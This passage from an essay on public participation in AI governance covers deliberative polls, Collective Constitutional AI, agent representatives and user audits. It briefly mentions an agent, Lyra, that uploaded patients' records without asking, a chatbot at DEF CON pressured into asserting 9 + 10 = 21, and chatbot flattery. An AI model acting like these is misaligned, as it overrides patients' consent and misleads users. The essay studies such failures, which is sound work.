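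Two deliberations in late 2025 came closer to the subject of value failures. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October poll about a Colorado law on software that makes decisions about people in areas such as work, healthcare and housing. The national sample had 202 participants and 273 controls, and the Colorado sample had 52 participants and 67 controls. Groups of this size can reveal only big effects, because on a question that divides people evenly, chance could produce a gap of about nine percentage points between the national groups and 18 between the Colorado groups.

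At the other event, 503 people in the United States and India deliberated about AI agents. Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash helped organise it. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks but were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were more open to such uses if the agent had to get the user's approval before finalising an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that participants consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. A rule requiring approval would guard against an agent like Lyra, which uploaded patients' records without asking, and people could arrive at that rule without any theory of why Lyra did it.

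### Writing rules for a model

In 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, let members of the public write rules for a language model. Anthropic was already training its models with a "constitution", a written list of principles. The model revises its draft answers to fit the principles and selects which answers fit best. Developers then train it further on the revised answers and these selections.

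About 1,000 Americans took part in a project called Collective Constitutional AI. Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) note in *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* that participants could contribute preferences for how a model should behave and vote on other people's. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. The organisers wrote a public constitution from the statements that had broad support across different groups of voters. About half of its content overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution.

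Anthropic then trained one model on the public constitution and a similar model on its own constitution. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) found in *Collective Constitutional AI* that the first model showed less bias in tests covering nine social categories, such as age and disability. The two models did about equally well on language and mathematics. On contentious subjects, the model trained on the public constitution tended to reframe the question positively rather than refuse to answer.

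The public's rules changed a model's behaviour, but one comparison between two models can't show that public input generally makes AI fairer, because the constitutions differed in many ways, any of which might have mattered. Choosing statements with broad support also favours rules that few people object to, so the method is less useful for settling disagreements, such as whether a chatbot should put an individual's wishes before the common good.

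The researchers tested the models but did not measure whether participants became more worried about AI, understood training better or noticed more failures afterwards.

Setting values might still help with flattery, a failure that users rarely notice. Someone who enjoys flattery during a conversation may vote for a rule against it at a calmer time. Developers who rely only on users' ratings will miss that second preference. This is plausible, but no one in these studies both voted on a rule about flattery and rated a flattering chatbot.

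Some of the public's input has reached commercial products. In 2024, Anthropic said it had added a principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. In 2025, OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people around the world on how its models should behave and adopted some changes to its published rules. The Collective Intelligence Project later ran international surveys called Global Dialogues. Its *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* describes a round with more than 1,000 people, who were cautious about letting AI act independently on their behalf. The findings informed the 2025 forum on AI agents.

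### Sending an agent to the meeting

Few people have time to deliberate on every rule for every system. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could deliberate on people's behalf. An agent interviews a person about an issue and then argues for that person's view in a discussion with other agents, while another AI system drafts the policy.

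The 746 American participants each tried three processes in random order. In each process, they divided a budget among four priorities on a subject in AI safety. On privacy, for example, the priorities were consent for the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, less data collection, and personal ownership of data.

| Process | What the participant did | Satisfaction (out of 10) |
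|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | Argued with four AI agents | 7.6 |
| Agent representative | Gave an interview, and an agent argued on their behalf | 6.9 |
| Single AI system | Gave an interview, and one AI system wrote the policy | 6.1 |

People liked having an agent represent them better than giving their views to one system, but they liked speaking for themselves best. They rated being represented by an agent and giving their views to one system about equally fair. Most felt that their agent had represented them accurately, though one person said theirs had been "steamrolled".

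Participants' own preferred budgets also changed, by an average of 15.4 percentage points after a direct discussion and 13.9 after an agent spoke for them. Speaking for oneself therefore seems to have slightly more effect. The size of either effect is harder to judge because no group divided the budget twice with nothing in between. People may split 100 points among four causes differently the second time even if nothing has influenced them.

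No developer retrained a model on the resulting policies, so we learn less from this experiment than from Collective Constitutional AI about how public input changes a system. But it does show how such input could go wrong. In nearly 6,000 discussions between agents representing simulated people, an agent pulled the final budget closer to its client's wishes when the client had told it to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Agents that spoke later also had more influence. A person who knew this could get more than her share, and 80% of the human participants were at least moderately worried about this kind of manipulation.

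It is also uncertain whether people would accept the method outside an experiment. The direct discussion was with AI agents, and participants were evenly split on whether they would rather send an agent or talk to other people. In a survey experiment reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025), 1,850 people read about a deliberation in which either AI or humans performed tasks such as running the discussion, and they rated the AI version lower. Anthis and colleagues themselves recommend using agents to amplify what people say rather than to replace them.

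### Looking for failures

In September 2020, Twitter users noticed that when the site cropped a tall photograph containing a white face and a Black face, the preview often showed only the white one. They posted test images, swapped the positions of the faces and compared the results. Twitter had tested the software before releasing it and found no evidence of racial bias. Its researchers tested it again and found that it favoured white people, with a 4% difference from equal treatment. In 2021, the company largely stopped cropping photographs automatically.

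In a user-led algorithm audit, the people who use a system collect its outputs and look for a pattern. This can reveal failures that no individual could confirm alone, such as bias in a hiring tool. Twitter users did not need to know how the site's software had learned to choose faces in order to audit it, but they were lucky that the site let them run as many tests as they liked and showed the results to everyone.

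The posts that spread most widely made the bias look larger than the 4% Twitter later measured, as expected when people share the most striking examples. Users found a real problem that the experts had missed, and the experts were then better able to measure it.

In *End-User Audits*, Lam and colleagues (2022) made the process more systematic. They asked 17 people without technical training to audit a popular system that scores how toxic online comments are. Each person labelled a few comments. The researchers' software then predicted how that person would label thousands of others and highlighted topics on which the person and the system probably disagreed. The participants found problems that formal audits had already identified, and some that had received little attention. For example, the system missed veiled hate and flagged slurs that the groups they once insulted have reclaimed.

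These users contributed knowledge of how people talk, much as Wynne's hill farmers contributed knowledge of sheep. An expert can test only for problems she suspects, and someone outside a group may never suspect that its members use an old insult affectionately. However, a user's disagreement with a system doesn't always mean the system is at fault. Reasonable people can disagree about whether a joke is hateful, and an audit can't settle whose judgement the software should follow.

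In red-teaming, unlike in an audit, people deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour. Companies usually hire specialists for it, but in August 2023 more than 2,200 people tried to make eight language models misbehave at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. Bloomberg reported that one student got a model to say that 9 + 10 = 21. The model first presented the sum as an inside joke, but after a few more messages it stopped presenting it as one. This was a vivid demonstration of something specialists already knew, that chatbots could give in to a persistent user. People at a hacker convention also aren't a cross-section of the public.

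It is still unclear whether such experience makes people better at noticing failures later. None of these projects tested participants some weeks afterwards and compared their scores with a control group's. Moreira and colleagues mention AI Failure Cards, a tool meant to deepen people's understanding of AI failures and collect their ideas for remedies, but people who understand a failure described on a card may still miss one at work.

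Taking part may help somewhat. The student at DEF CON saw a chatbot yield to pressure, which may be more memorable than a banner saying that chatbots do this. But she was looking for a failure and knew the right answer, and a person asking for advice about a quarrel has neither advantage. An afternoon of red-teaming could also just make people quicker to report a failure, whether or not there is one.

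A useful experiment would randomly assign some people to audit a chatbot for an hour and others to use it normally. A month later, both groups would work with a different chatbot that sometimes flattered them and sometimes gave deserved praise. If the auditors caught more of the flattery without rejecting more of the deserved praise, the audit would have improved their ability to tell the two apart.

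### Whether participation is a form of persuasion

Critics of public participation say it can make a decision look democratic when the organisers have already largely made it. They have reason to look closely at AI. Malkin and Alnemr (2024) report in *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all commissioned projects based on deliberative democracy.

One problem is that people choose whether to take part. For the 2023 Meta forum, the polling firm YouGov interviewed over 16,000 people, and only a third expressed interest in attending. Chang and colleagues call the participants highly representative, and after weighting they resembled their countries in age, gender and education. But weighting can't correct for enthusiasm. Before deliberating, 60% of the American participants had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot. Three months earlier, the Pew Research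 Center had found that 18% of American adults had used ChatGPT. The questions were not identical, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Self-selection matters much less in an audit than in a deliberative poll. The Twitter users who tested the cropping software weren't a representative sample, and they didn't need to be, because other people could repeat their tests. A deliberative poll is supposed to show what the public would think if it were better informed, so if mostly enthusiasts take part, the results reflect only the views of informed enthusiasts.

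Organisers also influence the result by deciding what participants discuss and whom they hear. Petit and Oleart observed the Belgian panel in person and accuse its organisers of "citizenwashing", meaning appearing to act for the public without seriously considering its input. They report that few of the more than 40 experts were critics of AI, and that trade unions and digital rights groups were missing. The reading list included books by the president of Microsoft and the head of its AI division. When members criticised AI in the early sessions, the organisers changed the speakers for the last weekend to "re-balance" the discussion.

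If that account is right, the fall in worry from 3.5 to 2.8 is hard to interpret, because the organisers were partly trying to produce it. In their defence, they let the members choose the themes, and Missions Publiques reasonably explains that a formal introduction to AI would itself have imposed a framework. But leaving out the introduction gave more weight to the demonstrations the members saw on the first day.

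Petit and Oleart are committed critics, and they have no measurements showing that the new speakers changed anyone's mind. Organisers who notice an unbalanced panel should arguably correct it, but they would be more convincing if they had set the balance of speakers before learning which way the members were leaning.

Companies can also fail to act on the results. Meta says that its forums inform its products, but its main example is a tool for muting people in its virtual worlds, which followed a forum about bullying there. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* lists several responses to such complaints. Meta promised to publish more about how it uses the results and to support independent researchers who study the data, while the lab promised calls with past participants about what had happened.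 Meta adds that the forums' influence may take time because they often address long-term questions. That may be true, but a company could give the same explanation for any result it has not acted on.

The most awkward objection is that participation can bring back the deficit model in a friendlier form. Siu described the rise in positive views of AI as evidence of "the value of informed discussion in shaping public opinion". But the discussion might have been just as informed if participants had gone home more worried. An organiser who counts warmer feelings as a success assumes, like the early defenders of nuclear power, that people who understand a technology will like it. It would be the same mistake for a campaigner to count only greater alarm as a success.

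Relative to the control groups, participants in all four countries became less willing to let chatbots secretly use their past conversations. A company would be unlikely to pay for that result, so the evidence does not show that the forums were merely advertising. But the agenda consisted of proposals about how chatbots should behave, so participants who wanted companies to build fewer chatbots, or to build them more slowly, could not vote for either.

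To avoid these objections, a hospital could say beforehand which results would change its plans and let local people add options to the agenda, including not using the chatbot. It could also let them test the chatbot themselves, much as the Cumbrian farmers helped to measure their own sheep.
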